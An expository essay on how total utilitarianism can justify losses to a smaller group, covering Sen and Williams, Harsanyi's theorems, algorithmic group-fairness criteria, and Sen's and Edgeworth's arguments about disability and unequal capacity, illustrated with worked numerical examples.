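# Total utilitarianism and minority welfare: when a larger sum justifies a loss to a smaller group

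## What total utilitarianism adds up, and what group fairness compares

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of utility, where utility means how well a person's life goes for that person. It belongs to a family of moral theories that Jeremy Bentham set out in the eighteenth century and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick later developed. The philosopher John Broome recounts in *Modern utilitarianism* that economists have shaped the theory throughout its history and that some still use it to design tax systems.

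Because only the sum of welfare counts, an outcome in which a small group loses heavily can still rank higher if a large group gains enough. Critics consider this a decisive fault, while many utilitarians accept the implication and argue that the alternatives are worse. The same arithmetic applies when a health service allocates organs by total benefit, or when an engineer trains an algorithm to make as few mistakes as possible overall. Computer scientists and philosophers who study such algorithms have tests for whether a decision rule is fair to different groups, but these tests compare rates of decisions rather than welfare.

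### Utility and its sum

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat utility as an index of how good a person's lifetime is from that person's own point of view. The index includes pleasure, the absence of pain, health, length of life, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. It need not match what the person chooses, since people sometimes choose on poor information or for the sake of others. Other writers define utility more narrowly, as pleasure minus pain or as the satisfaction of desires. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that "utility", "welfare" and "well-being" usually mean the same thing in this literature.

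If u₁ is the utility of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on up to the nth, then the value of an outcome is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

and one outcome is better than another exactly when its W is larger. Every person enters the formula once and with the same weight. Bentham's slogan for this was "Each to count for one and none for more than one". Broome warns against reading too much equality into the slogan: to value everyone's well-being equally is different from valuing equality in everyone's well-being. If the largest total comes from making a few people very well off and leaving the rest miserable, the formula ranks that arrangement first.

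A hypothetical choice between two policies illustrates the formula. Both policies affect the same 1,000 people, 900 in a majority and 100 in a minority.

| | Each of 900 in the majority | Each of 100 in the minority | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even policy | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Uneven policy | 56 | 10 | 51,400 | 51.4 |

Under the uneven policy, each member of the majority is better off by 6, which adds 5,400 to the total, and each member of the minority is worse off by 40, which subtracts 4,000. The total is 1,400 higher under the uneven policy, so total utilitarianism prefers it.

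MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Equality Objection*, use a similar case, comparing 1,000 people at 45 with 500 people at 80 and 500 at 20. They caution that readers tend to treat such figures as amounts of money. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but an extra unit of utility is by definition worth the same to whoever gets it, because the effect of being rich or poor is already in the number. Using a standard economic estimate of how quickly the benefit of extra money declines, they translate their example into $13,500 for everyone against $10,000 for half and $50,000 for the other half, and suggest that the unequal outcome then looks much less objectionable. The same caution applies to the two policies here, since the 10 is a level of welfare that already includes any resentment, insecurity or loss of standing.

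### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding the figures makes sense only if a unit of utility is the same size for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons, which are about whether one person is better off than another, from unit comparisons, which are about how large one person's gain or loss is relative to someone else's. The utilitarian sum requires unit comparisons but not level comparisons.

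The two policies show why. Suppose that the minority's utilities are all 60 higher than in the table, so that each member has 110 under the even policy and 70 under the uneven one. They are now better off than the majority under either policy, but each still loses 40 under the uneven policy, which still has a total 1,400 higher. Now suppose instead that the minority's true utilities are double those in the table, at 100 and 20. Each member then loses 80, or 8,000 in total, against a gain of 5,400 for the majority, and the even policy has the higher total. Multiplying the minority's utilities by anything above 1.35 reverses the ranking. An official who underestimates the minority's losses by a little over a quarter will therefore choose the wrong policy by the official's own standard.

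How to establish the right scale depends on what utility is. If it is felt experience, each person has direct access only to their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, each person's scale can run from their least preferred alternative to their most preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on whether this is fair, because someone content with cheap food then scores as high as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it. Measures based on resources, or on what people can do and be, avoid some of this trouble, but they are further from welfare as the person experiences it.

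One can also avoid the problem by defining a unit of utility as a unit of moral importance, an approach the economist Amartya Sen (1979) examines and sets aside in *Equality of What?*. Adding up is then correct by definition, but Sen objects that the resulting utilitarianism meets little resistance "because it says so little". Anyone who thought the minority's losses especially grave could assign them larger numbers. The sum is open to dispute only if the 10 describes how badly a life is going before anyone decides how much that matters.

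### Three claims inside one theory

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into three claims: actions are right or wrong according to their outcomes (consequentialism), the goodness of an outcome depends only on the utilities of the people in it (welfarism), and those utilities should be added together (sum-ranking). A person can hold any one of these without the others, and objections to the uneven policy differ by which claim the objector rejects.

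Someone who rejects consequentialism can accept that the uneven policy has the better outcome and still think it would be wrong to carry it out. Broome gives the standard example of police who are detaining a man they know is innocent while the public, convinced he is guilty, threatens to riot. Punishing him might prevent many deaths, but most people think it would still be wrong.

A critic of welfarism wants information that the table leaves out, such as whether the minority had a right to what it lost. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If only welfare counts, A's wish about B's reading matters more than his wish about his own, even though only his own reading is his affair.

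One can also accept both of these claims and object only to adding up utilities. Maximin, the rule that picks the outcome in which the worst-off person is best off, uses only the same 1,000 utilities. It selects the even policy because the lowest utility is 50 under that policy and 10 under the uneven one. Caring about outcomes, and only about welfare, is therefore not enough to favor the uneven policy. Total utilitarianism favors it because it sums utilities, a step the economist John Harsanyi tried to justify with his theorems about rational choice under risk.

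Sen and Williams describe the effect of the three claims as a progressive loss of information. Welfarism reduces everything true of 1,000 people to a list of 1,000 numbers. Sum-ranking then reduces the list to one number, and nobody can tell from 51,400 alone whether 100 people were at 10 or everyone was at 51.4. Sen and Williams compare people in this calculation to individual petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption. Sen concludes that, under sum-ranking, the smallest gain in the sum outweighs even the most blatant inequality. In the running example, if each member of the majority gained 4.45 instead of 6, the uneven policy's total would be 50,005. The policy would still rank higher, and its margin of 5 would be as decisive as a margin of 1,400.

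### Fixed and variable populations

Average utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest utility per person, W divided by n. Switching from the total to the average does not help the minority in the example, because the average is still higher under the uneven policy (51.4) than under the even one (50). The same 1,000 people exist whatever the government decides, and dividing both totals by 1,000 cannot change which is larger. Total and average utility therefore always rank the options for a fixed population the same way. As Sen and Williams remark, the division also does not restore the information about who has what.

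Total and average utilitarianism can disagree when a choice affects how many people there will be. If the even policy added 500 people with a utility of 20 each and left the original 1,000 at 50, the total would rise from 50,000 to 60,000 and the average would fall from 50 to 40. Sidgwick recognized this difference in *Methods of Ethics* and sided with the total. On his reading of utilitarianism, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is at its highest, which may be well past the point where the average is highest.

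Broome thinks neither the total nor the average quite captures the wish to make people better off. The 500 extra people raise the total without improving the life of anyone in the original 1,000. The average can likewise rise without changing the lives of those already there, as when people at 60 are added to a population at 50. Broome concludes that the problem is more basic than the choice between adding and averaging.

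Comparing outcomes with different population sizes also requires a meaningful zero point for utility. If both outcomes have 1,000 people, adding 10 to everyone's utility raises both totals by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If one has 1,000 people and the other has 1,500, the same change adds 10,000 to one total and 15,000 to the other, which can reverse the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues set zero at the utility of a neutral life. Under the total view, adding a person with utility above zero makes an outcome better if nobody else is affected, while under the average view the new person's utility must be above the existing average.

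Parfit's *Postscript* (2004) distinguishes choices where the same people exist in every outcome, choices where different people exist but in the same number, and choices where the number differs. Total and average utilitarianism rank outcomes the same way in the first two kinds. Parfit thought that the severe difficulties of population ethics might be confined to the third kind, and that they need not undermine judgements about the others.

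Total utilitarianism raises two questions that are easy to confuse because both involve a large sum. The first is whether a policy may make a minority worse off to produce a larger sum. This question arises with a fixed population and is just as pressing for average utilitarianism. The second is whether a large sum may come from many people at low utility, an implication that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. In its best-known form, this problem requires a population whose size can vary, and average utilitarianism avoids it.

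### What the group fairness criteria compare

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of a decision rule to be equal across groups. Interest in such criteria grew rapidly in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US jurisdictions use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely to have a high-risk score than white defendants who did not. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Each side in the dispute used a different one of these statistics as the measure of fairness.

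A bank deciding on loans is a simpler example. Let A be the applicant's group, either a or b. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group a.

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

If the bank approves 45% of applicants from one group, it approves 45% from the other.

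*Equalised odds* requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do applicants who would default.

*Predictive parity* requires equal success rates among those selected:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Of the people who receive loans, the same share repays in each group.

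These are the most common criteria, but the philosopher Brian Hedden has counted eleven in the literature. When groups repay at different rates, an imperfect rule cannot in general satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

None of the three formulas includes utility. Suppose that 900 majority and 100 minority applicants ask the bank for loans, and that half of each group would repay. The bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It then approves 45% of each group, and about 89% of the borrowers in each group repay, so all three criteria hold exactly. Now suppose that each rejected majority applicant can borrow from relatives and loses 2 units of utility, while each rejected minority applicant has nowhere else to go and loses 30. The 495 rejected majority applicants lose 990 units in total, and the 55 rejected minority applicants lose 1,650. The criteria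 don't measure these losses. They also can't be used to choose between the even and the uneven policy, because 56 and 10 are levels of welfare and that example includes no decisions about individuals from which to calculate a rate.

A larger group also has more weight in a sum, but not in a comparison of rates. A rate is a share of a group, so a group of 100 counts as much in the comparison as a group of 900. In a sum, changing the approval rate by one percentage point affects nine people in the majority and one in the minority, so if the stakes are equal for each person, the change counts nine times as much in the majority.

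"Minority" here means the numerically smaller group, which may or may not also be disadvantaged. Suppose the minority had started at 90 and fallen to 50 while the majority rose from 50 to 56. The total would rise from 54,000 to 55,400, the same gain of 1,400 as before, but the losers would have started out better off, and many people who object to the uneven policy would not object to this one. Some accounts of algorithmic fairness consider disadvantage rather than group size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fairness, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a predictive model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably reducing its accuracy for the advantaged group. By that standard, the model would be unfair even if the disadvantaged group were the larger of the two.

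## The argument that a gain to many can justify a loss to few

The argument for the uneven policy has four premises:

1. The right policy is the one with the best outcome.
2. How good an outcome is depends only on the welfare of the people in it.
3. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it.
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of these units, so one person's gain can offset another person's loss.

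Premises 1, 2 and 4 are the consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking that Sen and Williams distinguish. Premise 3, equal weighting, is easy to miss because the weights do not appear in the formula for W. Someone could accept the other premises but give the minority's welfare extra weight. In the running example, any weight above 1.35 would rank the even policy first.

The argument does not require that the minority deserves its loss, has agreed to it or will get anything in return. All 4,000 units of the loss count in full, and the policy ranks higher only because the majority gains more than that.

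### When the gains outweigh the losses

Suppose that the minority is a share b of the population, that each of its members loses l, and that each member of the majority gains g. Averaged over the whole population, the majority's gain is (1 − b)g and the minority's loss is bl. The total rises when the gain is larger:

(1 − b)g > bl, or equivalently g > bl / (1 − b)

In the running example, b is 0.1 and l is 40. The total rises because each member of the majority gains 6, which is more than the required 40/9, or about 4.44.

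Under this condition, the ratio of each loss to each gain also cannot exceed the ratio of the majority to the minority. If the majority outnumbers the minority nine to one, a loss of up to nine times the gain is acceptable.

| Minority's share of the population | Gain per head that offsets a loss of 40 per head | Loss per head that a gain of 6 per head offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 6 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 18 |
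| 10% | 4.44 | 54 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 594 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 5,994 |

The smaller the group, the more each member can lose without lowering the total, and this holds however small the group becomes. Even when the minority is 10% of the population, each member could lose 53 from a starting level of 50 and the total would still rise, although they would be left at −3, below the level of a neutral life. The same 100 people would be more exposed in a larger society. If the majority numbered 999,900 instead of 900, a gain of just over 0.004 each would offset a loss of 40 to each member of the minority.

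Total utilitarianism can still reach a different result from majority rule. If everyone voted for the policy that left them better off, the uneven policy would win by 900 votes to 100, however much the minority lost. Under total utilitarianism, it ranks higher only if each member of the minority loses less than 54. At a loss of 60 each, the minority loses 6,000 in total and the majority gains 5,400, so the even policy is better. A gain to a minority can also justify a loss to a majority. A policy that gives 60 to each of 100 people and takes 6 from each of 900 raises the total by 600, although it would lose a vote by 900 to 100.

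### "Everybody to count for one"

Bentham's slogan expresses premise 3. The familiar wording, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", comes from Mill, who attributed it to Bentham in *Utilitarianism*, but it is doubtful that Bentham wrote exactly this. According to Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, the only passage with similar wording is in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which the young Mill edited under Bentham's guidance.

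Bentham set out the idea at more length in an essay on representation, written at the start of the French Revolution. He imagined a benevolent being with no personal interest in anyone's fate. This being would value one person's happiness as much as the equal happiness of another, and would value a greater happiness more, in proportion to its size. Guidi finds two ideas here, that it does not matter whose happiness it is and that more happiness counts for proportionately more. An official who follows both may not discount a minority's losses because of who suffers them, but must let a larger gain elsewhere outweigh them.

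Mill thought that unless one person's happiness counted as much as another's, the greatest happiness principle would be "a mere form of words without rational signification". The philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that utilitarianism presupposes a more basic principle, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable whoever feels them, and that this is the principle of utility itself, not a premise behind it. He qualified this by asking for "proper allowance" for the kind of happiness, because he thought some pleasures were of higher quality than others.

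Sidgwick cited Bentham's slogan in support of a principle of equal distribution. The same total can be spread over the same number of people in many ways, and maximising the total does not determine which to choose. Sidgwick's principle favours the equal distribution, but only to break ties. In the running example, it would select the even policy if the majority's gain were exactly 40/9, and would have no effect at any larger gain. Later in the same book, Sidgwick reads the slogan more modestly, as making clear only that one person's happiness counts as much as another's.

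None of this explains why welfare should be added up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing, and notes that Mill is not even explicit about summing. Harsanyi tried to supply a justification in the 1950s.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi held that a moral judgement is the preference an observer would have without knowing which member of society they would be. His argument assumes that the observer follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, and so ranks prospects by the average of their possible utilities, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the observer has an equal chance of being each person and, when imagining life as someone else, takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

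In the running example, the observer has a 90% chance of being in the majority and a 10% chance of being in the minority. The uneven policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 10 = 51.4, and the even policy has 50, so the observer prefers the uneven policy. In general, an observer with a 1/n chance of being each of n people has an expected utility of W/n, the average utility. With a fixed population, the average ranks outcomes in the same way as the sum.

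Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, doubts that impartiality alone supports this conclusion. Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and from ignorance to equal probabilities. Neither step is compelling, and the second depends on the much-disputed rule that possibilities are equally likely when one knows nothing about them. John Rawls refused to use probabilities here and arrived at maximin, which Harsanyi criticised.

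The observer also has to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another, and two observers may compare them differently and so reach different sums. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, answers that the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility, so there is a single correct comparison, even though people know it only imperfectly. He accepts that estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, particularly for people from a very different cultural and social background, but denies that this makes them meaningless. This concession is important for a minority whose way of life is unfamiliar to the officials who do the estimating. Mongin finds that this causal account can give all observers the same formula but does not establish equal weights.

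### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also presented a theorem that needs no imaginary observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its assumptions in terms of what is good for people:

- What is better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory.
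- What is morally better or worse also follows expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This principle is called ex ante Pareto, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the risks will turn out.

From these it follows that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Two people, Ann and Bob, are enough to show why. Let V(a, s) be the moral value of an outcome in which Ann has utility a and Bob has utility s, and set V(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two bets on a fair coin. In one, heads gives Ann a and Bob s, while tails leaves both at 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and leaves Bob at 0, while tails gives Bob s and leaves Ann at 0. Ann has a 50% chance of a in both bets, and Bob has a 50% chance of s. The bets are equally good for each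 of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good morally. Since moral value also follows expected utility theory,

½V(a, s) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s)

and therefore V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s). When a choice affects only Ann, moral value has to agree with what is better for her, including between gambles, and this makes V(a, 0) a fixed multiple of a. The same goes for Bob. The result is V(a, s) = wa + vs, where w and v are positive weights.

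The theorem allows the weights w and v to differ. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

If a and s are the same level of welfare, the first bet always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second never does, but an egalitarian who accepts ex ante Pareto cannot prefer the first. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. Its defenders reply with cases in which rejecting it seems perverse. In *The Equality Objection*, Abel and Beth can each have 45 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. Each expects 50 from the toss and prefers it, so forbidding it for the sake of equality would go against what both of them want.

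The minority in the running example is not in this position, because its members know that they will be the ones at 10. Harsanyi's assumptions still imply that the uneven policy is better. If a lottery decided which 100 of the 1,000 people would be at 10, everyone would have an expected welfare of 51.4 and would prefer the lottery to a certain 50. By ex ante Pareto, the lottery is therefore better than the even policy. Every possible result of the lottery puts 900 people at 56 and 100 at 10, so by impartiality all the results are equally good. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between equally good results is as good as any one of them. The uneven policy is one of these results, so it is also better than the even policy.

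A critic can reply that the lottery is better than its results because it gives everyone a fair chance, while the uneven policy gives the 100 people no chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection in 1967 to the assumption that moral value follows expected utility theory. But small departures from Harsanyi's conditions do not help the critic much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that nearly satisfies the Pareto condition is still close to a weighted sum.

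### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The best-known objection is that the theorem, though correct, may not be about welfare. Expected utility theory derives its numbers from comparisons between gambles. If an apple for certain is as good for someone as a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, the theory places the apple halfway between the two, but it may not be halfway between them in how well off it makes that person. In remarks quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), Sen objected that Harsanyi has no independent concept of welfare that the social value could be a sum of. He called the result "primarily a representation theorem".

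The difference can reverse the ranking of the two policies. Suppose that 50, 56 and 10 measure welfare, and that people are cautious about risk, so that each person's utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their welfare. All of Harsanyi's assumptions can still hold. The even policy scores 1,000 × √50, or about 7,071, and the uneven policy scores 900 × √56 + 100 × √10, or about 7,051. Harsanyi's sum therefore favors the even policy, and the resulting theory is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

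Harsanyi's theorem leads to utilitarianism only if we also assume that the correct attitude to risks with one's own welfare is neutral, so that a life at 50 is no better than a coin toss between 100 and 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Broome's view that this is implausible at first sight. They suggest an indirect defence: the theorem and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality may be the least arbitrary one. This defence is weak, since most people would prefer the certain 50 and nothing in the theorem shows that they are wrong.

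The economist John Weymark makes a related point in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2004). He writes that expected utility theory concerns only the order in which people rank gambles, and that any transformation of the utility numbers that preserves this order represents it just as well. After such a transformation, the formula for moral value may no longer be a simple sum, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The additive form would then result from Harsanyi's choice of scale.

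Greaves considers the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not pick out an exact scale for measuring differences in welfare, so there was no established quantity that Harsanyi's numbers could fail to match. He was free to propose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. This helps Harsanyi only if there was no earlier scale, and anyone who thinks the square-root example makes sense already believes there was one.

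Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more formal reply. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that the utilitarian's welfare numbers must also be expected-utility numbers, and that anyone else who accepts the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. The result depends heavily on the assumption about gambles, which would fail if people's attitude to risk followed the square root of welfare. The weights may also be unequal, and a high enough weight on the minority's welfare would still rule out the uneven policy. Fleurbaey and Mongin present the result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism.

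### Diminishing marginal utility

Utilitarians usually add that large losses to a minority will seldom maximise welfare in practice, mainly because of diminishing marginal utility. The more of a resource people have, the less utility they get from one more unit. Bentham already relied on this principle. Guidi reports that, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham held that a richer person is happier than a poorer one, but not in proportion to the difference in wealth, and that total happiness is greater the closer the distribution is to equality.

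Sen explains the reasoning with a group dividing a cake. If the next crumb would do more for one person than the last crumb does for another, moving a crumb from the second person to the first raises total utility. The total is therefore highest when everyone's marginal utility is the same. If everyone also has the same utility function, meaning that the same amount of cake gives each of them the same utility, equal marginal utilities imply equal slices. For example, if two people share 100 units and each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal shares give a total of 14.1, a split of 64 and 36 gives 14, and giving everything to one person gives 10.

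Diminishing marginal utility protects a minority more when the minority stands to lose more. Suppose that all 1,000 people have an income of $10,000 and that utility rises with the logarithm of income. If 100 people lose $900 each, the other 900 have to gain $100 each to replace the money and about $105 each to replace the utility, so the minority gets hardly any extra protection. If the 100 lose $9,000 each, the others have to gain $1,000 each to replace the money and about $2,900 each to replace the utility. A policy that makes a minority destitute therefore has to produce a far larger gain elsewhere to be justified. Bentham thought that losses did further harm, including the pain of disappointed expectations and the alarm of others who fear that they will be next, and for such reasons he put security of property ahead of equality. These harms also count against taking from the rich to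 help a minority.

The argument doesn't apply to the running example, where the figures are already utilities. It can also fail for resources. Sen points out that if larger rewards make some people work harder, the size of the cake depends on how people divide it, and the highest total utility may require unequal slices even when everyone has the same utility function.

Goods that cannot be divided present another problem. Half a place on a training course is no use to anyone, and nobody needs two, so diminishing returns give an official no reason to spread the places more widely. Suppose that 100 people in the majority and 100 in the minority apply for 100 places, and that a place is worth 31 to each majority applicant and 30 to each minority applicant. The total is highest if every place goes to the majority, so the minority gets nothing because of a difference of about 3%. If both groups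 apply every year with the same figures, this result repeats every year.

When goods are divisible, maximizing total utility produces unequal shares if people differ in how much they benefit. Suppose two people share 100 units, and one person's utility is the square root of the units received, while the other gets twice as much utility from any given amount. The total is highest when the person who benefits more gets 80 units and the other gets 20. Their utilities are then 17.9 and 4.5, compared with 14.1 and 7.1 under equal shares. Sen calls the equality that utilitarians promise "egalitarianism by serendipity", because it depends on people happening to have the same utility function.

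Bentham was aware of this dependence. He proposed to assume that everyone has the same capacity for happiness, because nobody can measure the differences and no other general assumption is likely to be closer to the truth. The economist Francis Edgeworth later assumed that people's capacities differ, and argued from this on utilitarian grounds for an unequal distribution. Better measurement would remove Bentham's first reason. As Sen observes, an official who could show that a disabled person gets less utility from each extra dollar would have a utilitarian reason to give that person less.

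## Groups that gain less from the same resources

The minority in the running example loses because a larger group gains. A group of any size can also lose out under total utilitarianism because its members get less welfare than others from the same resources. Maximising the total equalises people's marginal utilities but may leave their levels of utility far apart.

### Sen's example of a disabled person

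In an example Sen discussed in 1979, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Sen gives no figures, but the earlier case of two people sharing 100 units fits his description, with the disabled person getting √x utility from an income of x and the other person getting 2√x.

One more unit is worth about 1/(2√x) to the disabled person at an income of x, and about 1/√y to the other person at an income of y. These amounts are equal when y is four times x, so total welfare is highest when the disabled person has 20 and the other has 80.

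| Aim | Income of disabled person and other person | Utility of disabled person | Utility of other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 20 and 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Equal incomes | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal utility | 80 and 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

When total utility is highest, the disabled person has a lower income and also gets less utility from any given income. Compared with equal incomes, this distribution raises total utility by about 5% and lowers the disabled person's utility by 37%. Equalizing utility also causes a large loss, leaving the total a fifth below its maximum.

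Members of the group lose more when the group is smaller. Suppose 1,000 people share 100,000 units, and 100 of them have the disabled person's utility function. The total is highest when each of the 100 gets 27 units and each of the other 900 gets 108. Compared with equal shares of 100, the minority loses almost three-quarters of its income so that everyone else can have 8% more. If 900 people had the disability, each of them would get 77 units and each of the other 100 would get 308.

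### Total and marginal disadvantage

Sen's result is that utilitarianism gives less to a worse-off person only if that person has lower marginal utility as well as lower total utility, at least where incomes are equal. Whether a disability meets this condition depends on how it lowers welfare. In the table below, the other person's utility is still 2√x, and there are 100 units to divide, as before.

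| Effect of the disability | Disabled person's utility from income x | Disabled person's income at the highest total | Utility of disabled person and other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves the benefit of any income | √x | 20 | 4.5 and 17.9 |
| It causes a loss that money cannot affect | 2√x − 5 | 50 | 9.1 and 14.1 |
| It makes 30 units of equipment necessary | 2√(x − 30) | 65 | 11.8 and 11.8 |

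When a disability creates a need for equipment, maximising the total compensates for it in full. Utilitarians can reply to Sen that, in practice, disadvantaged people usually gain more than others from extra money because they need it to buy something they lack. This is plausible for wheelchairs and hearing aids, but less so in health care, where a treatment may do less for a patient whose disability will remain afterwards.

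Even the equipment case depends on having enough resources. Suppose there are only 50 units, and the disabled person's utility is zero without the equipment. Spending 30 units on the equipment and splitting the other 20 equally gives each person a utility of 6.3, for a total of 12.6. Giving all 50 units to the other person produces 14.1. When resources are short, a need can therefore count against the person who has it if meeting it only in part does no good.

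### The Weak Equity Axiom

Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, had already turned the example into a formal test, the Weak Equity Axiom. Under this axiom, if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are the same, the best division of income must not give the first person less than the second.

To prove that utilitarianism violates the axiom, he supposes that the worse-off person's utility is m times the other's at every income, where m is between 0 and 1. When total utility is at its highest, an extra unit of income would add the same amount to each person's utility. At equal incomes, it would add more to the better-off person's utility, so that person must have enough extra income for diminishing returns to close the gap. This holds even when m is close to 1. In the square-root example, when m is 0.99, the worse-off person gets 49.5 units and the other gets 50.5.

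The axiom is less extreme than maximin because equal incomes satisfy it, while maximin would require equal utility here. Sen wanted a rule that considered who is worse off without considering only the worst off. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, describes the axiom as a kind of compromise between Rawls and Bentham.

An earlier version of the axiom, from 1973, was stricter and required the worse-off person to get more income than the other, not just as much. Matsuyama, in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, applies this version to Sen's example, where it requires the disabled person to get more than half the income. The philosopher James Griffin criticised the axiom, and by 1979 Sen accepted that his critique of the strict form was "telling". If the disabled person's utility were only 0.1√x, moving from equal incomes to 60 and 40 would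 raise it by 0.07 and lower the other person's by 1.5. The strict axiom would still require some transfer beyond equality, however little the disabled person gained from it.

Sen points out that his case against utilitarianism does not need the axiom. A person who thinks that disadvantage and the size of the benefit both matter may settle on 40 units for the disabled person in the original example and 60 for the other. This division violates both versions of the axiom, but it also does not produce the highest total. Giving some weight to how badly off someone already is would be enough to reject the utilitarian answer.

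### Edgeworth's hedonical calculus

A century before Sen's lecture, Edgeworth used the same reasoning to defend privilege. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he asked how to distribute means, labour and population to produce the greatest possible happiness. He said one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the same means give that person more pleasure, and the same increase in means gives a larger increase in pleasure.

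Edgeworth then distributes resources step by step. Everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The next unit goes to someone with the highest capacity, and the one after that to another person with the same capacity, because the first would now gain less from it. People with the second-highest capacity receive more only once a further unit would benefit them more than those above them. People with equal capacity end up with equal shares, and those with greater capacity end up with larger ones. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which reprints the article, Edgeworth compares the problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy.

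Edgeworth relied on the idea that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution to decide who has more of it, since the mathematics does not settle this. He placed the upper classes, the talented and men above other people, and found a utilitarian basis for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He thought the most advanced should get the most education, and suggested extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness. In his theory of population, people above a certain capacity would ideally have as many children as possible and those below it would have none, but he warned against sacrificing the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty.

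Edgeworth admitted that some of these applications rested on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. He attributed to William Thompson the objection that differences in capacity come from education, and dismissed it by appealing to heredity. If Thompson was right, Edgeworth's policy would help produce the differences used to justify it, because people without schooling would benefit less from other resources, and this would count as a reason to give them less again.

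Edgeworth did set some limits. He thought that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should get equal shares, because no amount of refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation. He still accepted that the happiness of some of the lower classes might have to be sacrificed to that of the higher classes.

Historians disagree about how fundamental the hierarchy is to Edgeworth's thought. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces it to Edgeworth's first book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877), in which each being's pleasure depends on a multiplier, k, that rises with its place in the "order of evolution". Baccini rejects the milder reading of Peter Newman, who thought that Edgeworth began with ordinary individual differences and added eugenics later. Some evidence supports Newman, since in the 1877 book Edgeworth recommends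 equality among what he calls "the modern Aryan races" and reserves privilege for cases with a wide evolutionary gap. But in the same book he already credits the cultivated man with an advantage over the pauper. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, views the book more favourably, as a forerunner of current research on measuring well-being, but notes its debt to eugenics.

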